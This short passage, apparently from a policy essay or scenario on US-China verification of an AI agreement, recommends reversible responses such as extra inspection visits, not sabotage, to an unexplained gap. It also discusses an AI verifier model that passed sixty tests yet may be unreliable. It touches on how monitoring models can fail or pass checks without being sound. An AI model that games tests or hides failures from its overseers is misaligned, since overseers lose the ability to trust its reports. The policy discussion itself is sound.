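If China's explanation doesn't account for the gap, the United States should begin with steps it can undo, such as demanding more visits or delaying its own next declaration by a few weeks, because the gap may later prove to be a clerical error and sabotage or the destruction of a data centre could not be reversed.

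The two governments should not put the verifier back into use just because nobody can find what went wrong. It could pass the next sixty tests for the same reason it passed the first sixty. They would do better to replace it with a model from a different source and continue the extra visits until the new model has its own track record.
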